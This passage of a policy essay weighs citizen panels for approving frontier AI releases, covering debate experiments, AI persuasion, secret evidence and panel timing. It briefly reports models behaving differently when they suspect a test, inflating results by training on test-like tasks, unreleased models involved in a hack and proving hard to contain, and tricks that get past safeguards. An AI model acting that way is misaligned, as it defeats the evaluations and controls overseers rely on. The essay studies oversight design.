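Mazur later came to think that the court didn't need judges. In a trial at Syracuse University, he asked two scientists who believed that power lines were dangerous to list their factual claims, and sent the list to scientists on the other side. The two sides had testified at the same hearings but had never communicated directly about their disagreements. The opponents called the claims vague and untestable. The two scientists rewrote them, and most of the opponents found the new list much better.

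By the end of such trials, few factual disagreements remained, and the existing data could not settle any of them. A panel of judges could only have reported that the data were insufficient. Mazur would keep a referee to help the two sides write down what they agree and disagree about.

Getting both sides to take part was harder. In every trial, the side losing the political fight wanted to participate, while the winning side had to be prodded. AI developers can mostly release what they like, so they have little to gain from a hearing, and a statute would probably have to compel them to attend.

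### When the judges are lay people

Replacing Kantrowitz's scientists with citizens removes Talbott's problem, since few people chosen by lottery have a firm view on how to test a model for dangerous abilities. People are also less likely to mistake a citizen panel's verdict for a scientific ruling. But citizens are less likely than scientists to notice a technical error that neither advocate points out, and a fluent speaker may sway them more easily.

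If nobody can settle the remaining disputes yet, members don't have to decide which expert is right. Suppose one expert puts the risk of a release at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 100,000. Members can ask what evidence would settle the matter and how long it would take to get. They can then make a value judgment about whether to allow the release in the meantime, knowing that the higher figure may be true.

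### The Cambridge review board

In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, put mostly lay people in charge of a scientific dispute. Harvard planned a laboratory for recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, and some scientists feared the research might create new diseases. After two crowded hearings, the city council voted 5 to 4 for a three-month moratorium on the riskier experiments, according to Science for the People's *Current Opinion*. The council also voted to set up an Experimentation Review Board.

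The city manager, James Sullivan, chose the members himself rather than at random, and explained his choices in a letter to the council (City of Cambridge, 1976). He rejected a mixture of supporters, opponents and neutral citizens because the two camps would have tried to win over the neutral members. He also rejected a board of scientists, because the issue had arisen from a dispute among scientists and few of them would come without preconceived views. He chose residents from different backgrounds, including a former mayor who ran a business, a structural engineer, and a nurse who was also a social worker. But the board was not entirely lay, since the city's health commissioner led it and another member was a doctor certified in infectious diseases.

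Sullivan gave the members the new federal safety guidelines and a lot of material from both sides. They could hire scientific consultants and ask Harvard and MIT for reports. They also heard scientists argue for and against the research, including in a mock trial with the board as the jury.

The board recommended allowing the research in laboratories with the second-highest of four levels of containment, under the federal guidelines and some extra restrictions. The Harvard Crimson reported that two prominent scientists on opposite sides, George Wald and Matthew Meselson, were both impressed with the board's work. The city's rules went further than the federal ones. For example, the National Library of Medicine notes that the committees overseeing the research had to include representatives of laboratory technicians.

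Praise from both sides is good evidence that the members understood the dispute, though it doesn't prove they reached the right answer. Their task was easier than an AI panel's would be, because the federal government had already written safety rules they could build on and they could visit the laboratories.

### Juries and an AI assembly

Courts have asked lay people to judge between experts for centuries. In *The American Jury* (1966), Harry Kalven and Hans Zeisel asked judges in about 3,500 criminal trials how they would have decided. The judges agreed with the juries in 78% of cases, and disagreed no more often when the evidence was difficult than when it was easy. Agreement with a judge is only a rough test of how well juries weigh expert evidence, since judges aren't scientists either.

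In 2011, Valerie Hans and colleagues tested how well 480 people from a jury pool understood expert testimony about an unfamiliar kind of DNA evidence in a mock trial. Most understood it moderately well, though some made mistakes, and those with more education did better. Law professors William Luneburg and Mark Nordenberg had proposed in 1981 that courts use juries of college graduates for complex cases. A citizen panel on AI limited to graduates might follow the testimony better, but it would no longer represent the public.

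The US Public Assembly on High Risk AI, the first national citizens' assembly on AI in the United States, met by video for eight days in October 2023. The political scientist Baobao Zhang and the Center for New Democratic Processes brought together 40 randomly selected people from 21 states. The participants heard from eight computer scientists and AI ethicists. According to Brookings, they discussed AI in health care, search, face recognition and government administration.

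Zhang (2024) reports in *Public Participation is Essential to Decide the Future of AI* that by the end nearly all the members felt informed enough to tell someone what AI is and does. Most wanted government agencies and courts, not developers, to decide who is accountable when an AI system causes harm. The members' confidence is encouraging, but it doesn't measure what they knew, and Zhang was assessing her own project. They were also considering familiar uses of AI, and nobody asked them to choose between experts with widely different estimates of the chance of extinction.

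### Experiments with AI debaters

AI researchers have run experiments that resemble a small science court to test whether people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Two copies of an AI model argue for opposite answers to a question, and a person who knows less than the models do picks an answer. For comparison, other people hear from only one AI adviser, which argues for the wrong answer half the time. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

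| Experiment | Subject | Accuracy with two debaters | Accuracy with one adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, 2024 | A story that the judges couldn't read | 88%, compared with 60% unaided | 78%, compared with 60% unaided |
| Rahman and colleagues, 2025 | Claims about COVID-19 | Rose from 63.2% to 70.1% | Fell from 61.4% to 60.0% |
| Carro and colleagues, 2026 | Little-known science and technology | Rose from 41.3% to 57.6% | Fell from 51.3% to 48.8% |

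The high scores in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) may be partly due to software that checked debaters' quotations from the story and marked those that matched the text. In tests with AI judges, verdicts were more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when a single adviser was more persuasive. This suggests that a panel benefits from skilled advocates as long as both sides have them.

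People in the later experiments already had beliefs about the subject, as panel members often will. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited 68 people with either mainstream or skeptical views on COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*. When people started with the right answer and a single adviser argued for the wrong one, they ended with the right answer only 49% of the time.

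Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, made sure that about half their judges began with a false belief about the topic, which helps explain why accuracy started below 50%. Debate improved accuracy, but the judges were still wrong 42% of the time. Some judges then talked in small groups for three to ten minutes, which made no real difference (63.0% before and 62.2% after). Pooling votes without discussion raised accuracy more, from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when more confident judges had more weight. A panel deliberates for days, so this is weak evidence against deliberation, but it is another reason to have members answer privately first.

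Other results are less encouraging. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people who had extra help checking an AI model's answers did no better overall than people who only consulted the model. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites a comparison of four oversight methods. Debate had the highest success rate, but every method's success rate fell as the supervised AI system became stronger.

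All three debate experiments used questions with known answers and two equally able debaters. Nobody can look up the answers to questions about catastrophic risk from AI, and one side of that debate may have far more money and information than the other.

### AI that persuades panel members

AI can already persuade people better than the human experts who might appear before a panel, at least in writing. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) had AI models and people try to change strangers' views on British policy. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the issues and did about eight hours of paid research. AI still moved people 4.6 points further than the debaters did on a 100-point scale of agreement. Among people who had opposed a policy, 48% supported it after talking to AI,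 compared with 24% to 34% for the various groups of human persuaders. In a separate test, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising money for charity.

AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, and about 12 when the researchers limited it to human speed and message length. Under those limits it tied with the debaters, who by then had received extra coaching. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and listeners mostly couldn't tell them apart.

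These listeners heard only one side, so they were more like people with a single adviser than people watching a debate. The danger to a panel is therefore greatest when only one side has a powerful model. A developer could use its best system to draft a witness's answers, and members might go home and ask the developer's chatbot whether the developer's critics are right. Organizers can limit the length of written testimony and require both sides to disclose their use of AI. They can't realistically stop members from using chatbots at home, but they could offer one that presents the strongest arguments on both sides.

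Waiting before the vote might also help. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. They didn't measure how much remained after a few weeks, which is as long as most panels could wait.

### Safeguards and their costs

When members choose some of the witnesses, as jurors did in Adelaide in 2016, the organizers have less control over what the panel hears. But members new to the subject don't know whom to ask for, and may choose whoever is famous or speaks well. Each side could nominate experts and explain in a sentence what each expert would add. Members could then pick from the list after the first hearings, when they know what is missing. Witnesses would need to be available at short notice, or the panel would have to add a session.

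Equal funding lets critics hire researchers and prepare as thoroughly as a developer does. A levy on developers could pay for it, provided they had no say in who received the money. To know as much as the developer, critics would also need access to the model, and the developer may still withhold some of its evidence. If 95 of 100 specialists think a safeguard works, giving each side equal funding and time can make the question look far more open than it is. Panel members should hear how many specialists hold each view and how many of those work for developers.

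Listeners are bad at spotting false claims, so an independent fact-checker is useful, but thorough checking takes a lot of work. If 12 witnesses each made 40 checkable claims, checking them all at three hours per claim would take 1,440 hours, or about nine people working full time for a month. Checking only the claims that panel members say might change their votes would take much less time. A fact-checker may still miss a misleading selection of true numbers, so each side also needs time to reply.

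Training members to question experts takes only a few hours. MosaicLab's *Enhancing participants' critical thinking capacity* describes exercises in which members of three Australian panels learned to look for doubtful facts and missing information before they met the speakers. MosaicLab, which helped run the study, found that members got clearer and more relevant answers, but it did not compare them with a similar untrained group.

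The best value is probably an agreed statement of the dispute, along the lines of Mazur's lists. For a model that might help someone make a pathogen, part of it could look like this:

| Status | Statement | What members can do |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed | In tests, 1 in 1,000 attackers got past the safeguards | Use it as a starting point |
| Disputed | Real attackers would be more skilled than the testers | Ask each side what evidence would change its mind |
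| Unknown | How the model behaves when it doesn't suspect a test | Decide whether to allow the release without knowing |

Writing such a statement might take a referee and a few experts several weeks. A side that benefits from delay could dispute every line, so the referee would need a deadline and the power to publish the statement without that side's agreement. The experts might also leave out an assumption that both sides share, such as that someone will release the model eventually. Members should therefore be able to add their own questions and require both sides to answer in writing.

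## Judging on secret evidence

Developers and their critics can write an agreed statement only about evidence both have read, and much of the evidence on a frontier release is secret. Before approving a release, a panel would want at least four kinds of information that someone might withhold.

| Evidence | What members would want to learn | Who might withhold it, and why |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous-capability tests | How much the model helps a novice make a pathogen | The developer, because the model's answers could serve as instructions |
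| Security weaknesses | How easily someone could get past the safeguards or steal the model | The developer, because attackers could use them |
| Training details | Whether the model practiced on tasks like the safety tests | The developer, because rivals could copy its methods |
| Government intelligence | Whether hostile groups are trying to misuse the model | Spy agencies, because it could expose their sources |

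### Three reasons for secrecy

If testers found prompts that made a model explain how to produce a virus, publishing the prompts would endanger everyone, and they may have to stay secret permanently. The remedy is to give panel members the results without the prompts. Members lose little this way, because they only need to know how often the prompts worked.

National security secrets belong to the government, and a leak could get an informant killed. But an agency can exaggerate this danger, and outsiders can't tell when it does. The panel needs someone independent, such as a judge, who can read the material and make the agency either give the panel a version it can use or stop relying on the material.

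When evidence is kept secret for commercial reasons, a leak mainly hurts the company. A confidentiality agreement with heavy damages gives the company some protection, and the secret loses value as rivals catch up. A legislature could also require the developer to disclose the evidence to the panel as a condition of approval, since the developer is asking to expose the public to a risk.

The security and commercial reasons for secrecy overlap in practice. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of its safety information could help malicious actors, while some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. A developer might say that leaking a training method would be dangerous when it mainly fears losing customers. Whoever rules on secrecy should therefore ask, for each item, who would be hurt by a leak and for how long.

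### How courts handle secrets

Judges and licensing boards have dealt with this problem for decades. None of the procedures in the table requires lay jurors to have security clearance.

| Procedure | Who sees the secret itself | Who decides the case |
|---|---|---|
| Classified Information Procedures Act (US criminal trials) | The judge and cleared defense lawyers | Usually a jury, which sees the same substitute as the public |
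| "Silent witness" evidence (US criminal trials) | The judge, lawyers, witness and jurors | A jury |
| British closed hearing | The judge, government lawyers and a special advocate | Judges, with no jury |
| US trade secret trial | The judge, outside lawyers, experts and jurors | A jury or a judge |
| US nuclear licensing | The licensing board, regulator, company and approved outsiders | The board, with no jury |

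Congress passed the Classified Information Procedures Act in 1980, partly because defendants could escape trial by threatening to disclose secrets. The Congressional Research Service's *The Classified Information Procedures Act (CIPA)* (2024) describes how it works:

1. The defense tells the court and the prosecutors which classified information it expects to use.
2. The judge decides, in private if necessary, which of it is admissible.
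3. The government can offer a substitute, either a summary or a statement admitting the facts that the secret would tend to prove. The judge must accept it if the defendant can still make substantially the same defense.
4. If the judge rejects the substitute and the Attorney General still objects to disclosure, the information stays secret. The judge must then dismiss the charges, unless that would not serve justice, in which case the judge can drop some of them or rule against the government on the point concerned.

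A summary has to be neutral, but when the government asks to keep material from the defense, the judge may hear only the government's argument. Defense lawyers generally need clearance, and some have been unable to share what they read with their clients. The act doesn't cover civil cases, where the government can use the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out completely.

Prosecutors have sometimes tried to show secrets to jurors while hiding them from the public. They proposed doing so on a large scale in the case of two former lobbyists accused of passing on defense secrets. Jurors would have read the full documents and heard recordings through headphones, while the public got redacted pages and static. Witnesses would have used codes, so that Monaco might be "Country A" for one witness and "Country B" for the next. In *United States v. Rosen*, Judge Ellis (2007) rejected the plan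 because it would confuse the jury and severely limit cross-examination, since a lawyer cannot easily show that a supposed secret was in the newspapers without saying what it is. He also doubted that the material needed such strict protection if the government was willing to show it to jurors without security clearances.

Ellis still allowed for narrow exceptions, and cited a spy trial that closed for five minutes to protect one fact. Prosecutors then made a more limited proposal, which Ellis reviewed in a sealed hearing over eleven days. The prosecutors dropped the case in 2009, partly because of what a trial would have disclosed.

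In a British closed hearing, the government presents some of its evidence without the other party or their lawyers present. A security-vetted lawyer, called a special advocate, represents the absent party's interests. She can cross-examine witnesses and argue that more of the evidence should be disclosed. But once she has read the secret material, she generally can't discuss the case with the person she represents without permission, so she can't ask whether there is an innocent explanation. In 2009 the Law Lords ruled that terrorism suspects under control orders must learn enough of the case against them to give their advocate effective instructions. Most special advocates told the government in 2011 that closed hearings were inherently unfair, but Parliament extended them to civil claims in 2013. Lord Kerr, a Supreme Court judge, had warned that evidence nobody can challenge may positively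 mislead.

Trade secret cases rely more on promises. Under a protective order, a company hands its documents to the other side's outside lawyers and experts, who agree not to show them to their client's engineers. At trial the judge can send the public out while the jury stays, as happened for some testimony in the 2018 trial of the self-driving car company Waymo's suit against Uber. Companies often mark far too much as confidential, and judges sometimes let them. In 2016 a federal appeals court threw out the approval of an antitrust settlement because the lower court had sealed key documents without good reason.

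Nuclear licensing is the closest parallel to approving an AI release, because outsiders can contest a dangerous project before it starts. People who might be affected by a planned plant can ask the Nuclear Regulatory Commission for documents it has withheld. They often have to apply within ten days of the official notice, and must explain why they need documents they have never seen. They sign a confidentiality agreement to see commercial information, and also need fingerprinting and a background check to see detailed security plans. The commission can still refuse, as it did when a California group, San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, wanted a closed hearing on how terrorists might attack a nuclear waste store. A federal appeals court upheld the refusal in 2011.

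### The redacted METR assessment

In 2026 Anthropic let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, investigate how much AI was accelerating the company's research. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what it saw, which includes training data on several measures, the computing power used, test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (range roughly 1.3 to 3 times).

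According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could accelerate other developers. METR was free to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It also acknowledged that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

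A panel that read this assessment would learn METR's conclusion but not whether other experts would draw the same one from the same evidence. The missing data could also change members' minds. Mowshowitz thinks someone who looks only at public models can argue that progress has not sped up, apart from one jump, but he thinks the results for internal models rule this out.

Even an accurate summary can leave the wrong impression. In August, Anthropic publicly reported that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic put its central estimate just under 2 in the private version of the report and added that the true figure might plausibly be above 2. METR calculated that one indicator implied 1.97. Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely too high than too low, but "roughly 2" would have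 been more informative than "less than 2". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

A committee of the British House of Commons has not been able to see the evidence either. On December 4 Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused on commercial grounds to give it the unredacted assessment. She accepted that withholding the assessment makes METR's work hard to verify. The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), wrote back the same day to ask for it in confidence by December 11. He pointed out that a good reason not to publish information may not justify keeping it from a committee that can protect it. A citizen panel will need a legal right to the evidence, since even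 a committee of elected legislators has had to ask twice.

### The secret US testing framework

Nobody outside the federal review process knows what it means for a model to pass, so a panel would have little basis for taking comfort from a pass. In August 2026, the White House finished its framework for reviewing models before release, and Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reports that only participating companies will get the details. Sources described parts of the framework for Axios' *Scoop* (2026). It applies only to closed models, whose developers keep the underlying files to themselves, that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, but it does not clearly define "state-of-the-art".

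The framework is not classified. *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit by the nonprofit Protect Democracy to obtain it, quotes a White House official who said the government was not going to "broadcast" every unclassified document to everyone. The government has already shared the framework with developers, so withholding it from everyone else does not stop developers from training their models to pass a known test, which would be a better reason for secrecy.

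Secrecy may also make the reviews less thorough. Semafor reports industry concern that companies that were not briefed may not volunteer for a review they know little about. Gizmodo, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that officials told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the main federal testing unit, to pause public reports on its model reviews.

If a panel has to rely on government tests, its statute should require officials to publish the standard a model must meet. Individual test questions can stay secret, as they do in school exams.

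### What redaction does to a verdict

A developer that chooses what panel members see has a strong incentive to include good results, so the panel's approval means only that members liked what the company showed them. A refusal is easier to trust because the developer could usually have disclosed anything that would have helped its case.

If the evidence is secret, people outside the panel also cannot check whether they would agree with its vote. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that outsiders may have to trust that evaluators are not lying, but should not also have to trust their judgment on hard scientific questions. She thinks METR came close to this standard in its report on the hacking of Hugging Face, and that a careful reader can interpret the findings about as well as she can. Publishing the evidence also makes it easier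 to spot evaluators who are too friendly to the companies they assess.

### Four designs and one release file

A panel can deal with secret evidence in four main ways. Its members could get clearance and read everything. A cleared advocate could read it for them. An independent evaluator could write a summary and certify that it leaves out nothing important. Or the panel could follow a rule that evidence a developer withholds counts against release.

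To compare them, suppose a panel has to decide on a model that might help someone cause a pandemic, and the limit for that risk is 1 in 10,000 a year. Everyone accepts that 50 people a year would try, and that 1 in 500 of those who got past the safeguards would succeed. The developer's public file states only that the risk is within the limit. The secret evidence has four parts:

- In tests, 1 in 1,000 attackers got past the safeguards.
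- One trick gets past them 1 time in 20, and a fix will take six weeks.
- The model practiced on tasks much like the safety tests, so its results may be too good.
- A spy agency believes that one of the 50 likely attackers knows the trick.

Going by the test results alone, the yearly risk is exactly at the limit:

50 × 1/1,000 × 1/500 = 1/10,000

The attacker who knows the trick roughly doubles it:

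(49 × 1/1,000 + 1/20) × 1/500 ≈ 1/5,000

A sensible person who read the whole file would hold the model back for six weeks and then test it on unfamiliar tasks.

| Design | What members learn | What they can decide | What the public can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared members | Everything | To wait six weeks and order new tests | Little beyond the verdict |
| Cleared advocate | That she has serious concerns and advises a delay | To wait, on her word | Whatever a judge lets her disclose |
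| Certified summary | The risk is twice the limit until a fix in six weeks, and the tests may flatter the model | To wait six weeks and order new tests | The same summary |
| Withheld evidence counts against release | What kinds of evidence the developer is withholding | To refuse until it discloses more | That the developer withheld evidence |

Giving members security clearance lets them see the most information, but a hundred people are more likely to leak than a few. If each person had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking, the chance of a leak would be about 5% for a committee of 11 and 39% for a panel of 100. Members would also become targets for thieves. Attackers stole a key from METR in March 2026 and probed its systems in May, though METR (2026) believes they got no sensitive information. A panel could reduce the danger by keeping documents in a guarded reading room and leaving the trick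 itself out of them, since members don't need it.

Having an advocate read the secret evidence on the panel's behalf would keep the number of readers small. But panel members would have to take the advocate's word for what she found, whereas a British special advocate argues before a judge who has read the same secrets. The panel's advocate would need a judge who could order more disclosure. Members should also be able to send her questions after she has read the file, which is when British advocates lose contact with the people they represent. Since members disagree, she should test the evidence for both sides rather than argue for refusal.

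A certified summary lets members give their reasons in public, and METR has already certified redactions. In 2025 it reviewed an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models and found the redactions justified on balance and accurately marked (METR, 2025). METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, certifies that no redacted information was important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise.

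The certifier has to see all the evidence, though. An evaluator without access to the intelligence would put the invented model's risk exactly at the limit, and members might approve it. Developers can also refuse to cooperate. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reported in September that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a British government institute for testing. California's law is a partial remedy. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) describes the law's approach as trusting companies to disclose evidence about risk while giving government bodies the power to check it.

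The rule against withheld evidence gives developers a reason to cooperate. If members know that the safeguards have a weakness, but not who knows about it or how often attempts to exploit it succeed, they could assume the worst plausible case, in which all 50 attackers know about it and 1 attempt in 20 succeeds. That would put the risk at 1 in 200, or 50 times the limit, so the developer would benefit from disclosing the real rates. American courts put similar pressure on prosecutors, who may lose the case if they insist on keeping information secret.

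A rule that counts missing evidence against release works badly for government intelligence, which the developer doesn't have and so can't disclose. An agency could block any model by withholding what it knows. The rule would also punish a developer for withholding instructions for making a virus, unless a judge could exempt those instructions. It should apply only to evidence that the developer could safely show the panel.

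A combination would work best. Panel members and the public would read the same certified summary, which avoids the two versions that Ellis rejected. An advocate with security clearance could challenge the summary before a judge, and the evaluator would also need clearance to read the intelligence. If the developer still refused to disclose commercial secrets, that would count against release. In the invented case, readers of the summary could learn that the model was over the limit until the developer fixed it, without learning about the trick or the agency's source.

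### Who could pass the vetting

This combination also avoids vetting the members. American security clearances are normally open only to citizens, and investigators ask about debts, drug use, criminal records and relatives abroad. Sarah Shannon and colleagues estimated in 2017 that 8% of American adults, and 33% of Black men, had a felony conviction as of 2010. A conviction makes a clearance harder to get, though it doesn't always rule one out. Close family in China can also count against an applicant, although people with relatives there may have a useful view of an AI race between China and the United States.

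Quotas cannot fully correct this. Organizers could fill every seat reserved for Black members or immigrants, but only with people who passed, and those people may see the police, the government or foreign rivals differently from those who failed.

Some people would also refuse to let the government investigate them. Suppose 40% of the public opposes a release. If 50% of opponents and 80% of everyone else agree to vetting, opponents make up only 29% of the remaining candidates (0.20/0.68). The opposite bias arises when worried people are more eager to volunteer. The two biases might partly cancel out, but organizers could not count on it.

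An agency that can reject members without giving reasons could also use vetting to remove critics. American courts have never required jurors in classified cases to have clearance, and Ellis questioned whether excluding those who failed a check would even be constitutional. A panel could likewise rely on confidentiality agreements and penalties for leaks instead of vetting. If a government insists on vetting, organizers should ask people about their attitudes to AI beforehand and publish how the answers differ between those who passed and those who refused or failed.

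## Keeping pace with AI releases

Vetting would also lengthen an already slow process. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė, who studied 289 citizen panels for the OECD, found that most took six to seven months from start to finish. Recruiting members by two-stage lottery took three to eight weeks. Preparing the briefing and agenda took 12 weeks or more in about half the cases. The average citizens' jury then met for four days over five weeks, and the average citizens' assembly for 19 days over 47 weeks.

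AI developers can release new models faster than a typical panel can reach a decision. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 two and a half months after Opus 4.5 (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). It released Fable 5 in June and Fable 5.2 on November 9 ("Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2," Anthropic, November 2026). A developer releasing a model every two and a half months would release two more before a new panel could vote on the first. The June executive order gives federal officials at most 30 days with a model before release, about a sixth of the time a typical panel takes.

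The abilities of the best models also change while a panel is at work. METR measures them by time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human working time, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, estimate that time horizons on mostly software tasks double about every 3.6 months and now reach up to 27 hours. Over six months they would grow by a factor of:

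2^(6/3.6) ≈ 3.2

If the best models could do 27-hour tasks when the invitations went out, they could do 86-hour tasks by the time the panel voted. Over the 47 weeks of an average citizens' assembly, the length of the tasks they could do would grow eightfold.

The growth rate of AI time horizons is more reliable than the estimates of their length in hours. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reran the analysis with different assumptions. The doubling time always changed by less than 10%, but the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. In January, METR (2026) estimated that the doubling time since 2023 was about 131 days, which would mean that horizons grow by a factor of 2.6 in six months.

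When the time horizon triples, a briefing on what models can do goes out of date before the vote, though the danger hasn't necessarily tripled. A limit on risk itself lasts longer, so six months is an acceptable time for setting one. Experts may need as long. *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI* (Kornbluh, 2026) describes a framework from Senator Mark Kelly that would give federal agencies six months to publish AI hazard levels and safeguards. Speed matters much more when a panel is deciding whether to approve a particular release.

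### One release under three designs

A government could recruit a new panel for each release. It could keep a standing pool of, say, 1,000 trained people and draw 100 of them by lottery when a case came up. Or it could have a standing panel of 100 that met one weekend a month.

In *Innovative Citizen Participation and New Democratic Institutions*, Česnulaitytė reports that the average jury has 34 members and costs about €67,000. With four days of meetings, that is about €480 per member per day. The table applies this rate to all three designs and includes two days of training a year for everyone in the pool. The times for the new panel are based on the OECD figures, and those for the other two designs are guesses.

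| Step | New panel | Panel from a pool | Monthly panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finding members | 56 days | 7 days, during preparation | None |
| Preparing the evidence | 84 days | 21 days | 21 days |
| Waiting for a meeting | None | None | 0 to 30 days |
| Hearings and vote | 35 days (4 of meetings) | 10 days (4 of meetings) | 2 days |
| Publishing reasons, vote by legislators | 7 days | 7 days | 7 days |
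| **Total** | **182 days** | **38 days** | **30 to 60 days** |
| Yearly cost, 24 releases | €4.6 million | €5.6 million | €1.2 million |
| Yearly cost, 2 releases | €0.4 million | €1.3 million | €1.2 million |

The true costs would probably be higher, because about half the OECD's panels were local and 43% of those with data paid their members nothing. An average citizens' assembly costs €1.8 million, which for 100 members would be about twice the daily rate used here. Česnulaitytė also expects a one-off panel to cost more than one in a permanent system, so the table may understate what a pool saves. Money is not the main obstacle, though. Kornbluh puts the federal AI testing center's budget at about $10 million a year and Anthropic's stock market value at $1.5 trillion, so a small levy on developers could pay for any of these designs.

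Each shortcut makes the verdict worse in some way. Recruiting a new panel while others prepare the evidence would cut the total to 126 days, but members would have no say in the briefing. A pool can supply members in a week, but only those who can attend at such short notice, which is hard for shift workers and parents of small children. Three weeks of preparation gives critics little time to test the model. If the hearings last ten days instead of five weeks, members have less time to read and talk to their families, and a persuasive witness's influence has less time to fade. Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė report a common finding that a rushed process leads to a rushed decision.

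A monthly panel with 24 cases a year would have one day per case, compared with four under the other designs. It could finish in 30 days if the developer submitted its evidence exactly three weeks before a meeting. A panel drawn from a pool would miss the federal window by eight days, so the statute should require developers to submit their evidence earlier.

Chwalisz and Česnulaitytė also reproduce a list from the Kettering Foundation, an American research group, of issues that don't suit public deliberation. It includes issues that need only a yes or no answer and those that require an immediate response. Whether to approve a release could be both. Organizers can fix the first problem by asking the panel on what conditions, if any, the company may release the model.

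### When members become insiders

Members of a standing panel would get better at the work because they would learn the jargon and remember what a developer promised last time. But with 24 releases a year, someone who served for two years would judge 48 models and might come to think like the people who make them, or hope for a job with a developer. Lobbyists and hackers would also have two years to target the same hundred people.

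The workload would also drive out members with less free time. The OECD's ongoing juries met for an average of 11 days over two years, while a panel meeting one weekend a month would meet for 48 days over the same period. The people who stayed might be mostly retired or unusually interested in AI.

A pool has this problem only if its members are called often. At 100 people per release, two disputed releases a year would need 200 people, so each person in a pool of 1,000 would have a one in five chance of serving that year. With 24 disputed releases, the average person would serve more than twice a year.

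There are few precedents. The OECD counted 41 permanent arrangements for citizen panels in 2023, up from 22 in 2020, and most were local or regional. In Ostbelgien, the German-speaking part of Belgium, a permanent citizens' council chooses the topics and temporary panels deliberate on them. *Eight Ways to Institutionalise Deliberative Democracy* (OECD, 2021) lists this combination first among its models. The combination would suit AI because the permanent members could follow the technology and call for a panel without voting on any release themselves.

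Organizers can also check whether experienced members' views have drifted from the public's. Once a year, they could have a new panel judge the same model on the same evidence as the experienced panel. With 100 members on each panel, the votes would have to differ by about 14 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

Vergne, in *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse*, thinks lottery panels can keep up with technology because each can reconvene quickly. He points to ten European panels that brought together about 2,000 citizens in total. These panels are good evidence that people from many countries can deliberate together, but not that they can judge a new model in a month.

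### The point of decision

The best time for a verdict depends on what members need to know and what they want to prevent.

| When the panel decides | What members can know | What a refusal can prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer's plans, security and past record | Every danger from the model |
| Before internal deployment | Results of tests on an isolated model | Misbehavior inside the company, and faster AI research with the model's help |
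| Before release | Fuller tests and the company's own experience | Misuse by the public |
| After release | How people really use the model | Further harm, if the company can still withdraw it |

A panel that decides only before release may decide too late. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) reports that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Unreleased models were responsible for the Hugging Face hack. Many employees no longer believe that the strongest internal models can be safely released, and staff are debating whether to keep future ones for internal use only. If a company never released its best model, it would not need approval from a panel that only reviews releases.

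Internal models can also help build their successors. METR attributes most of Anthropic's recent acceleration to AI doing research. Mowshowitz writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves, less than a year away. An average citizens' assembly takes about that long.

An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe and that the company's responsibility starts in training. The company had delayed the start of training for one recent model to improve security. A panel could require such precautions, but before training it would know little about the model's capabilities.

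The best time to review the most capable models is probably before the company uses them widely itself. Kornbluh reports that a bill from Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs would have government-assigned testers check models before release or "broad internal use". The law would have to define "broad". One test might be whether the model can change the company's code or run experiments without a person approving each step.

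The public can't see when internal use begins, so someone inside has to report it. Kornbluh describes a California plan for state-licensed auditors to oversee the largest labs continuously, and these auditors could refer cases to a panel. Even then, the first tests carry some risk. Mills's sources say the strongest models have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests.

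### Models that nobody can recall

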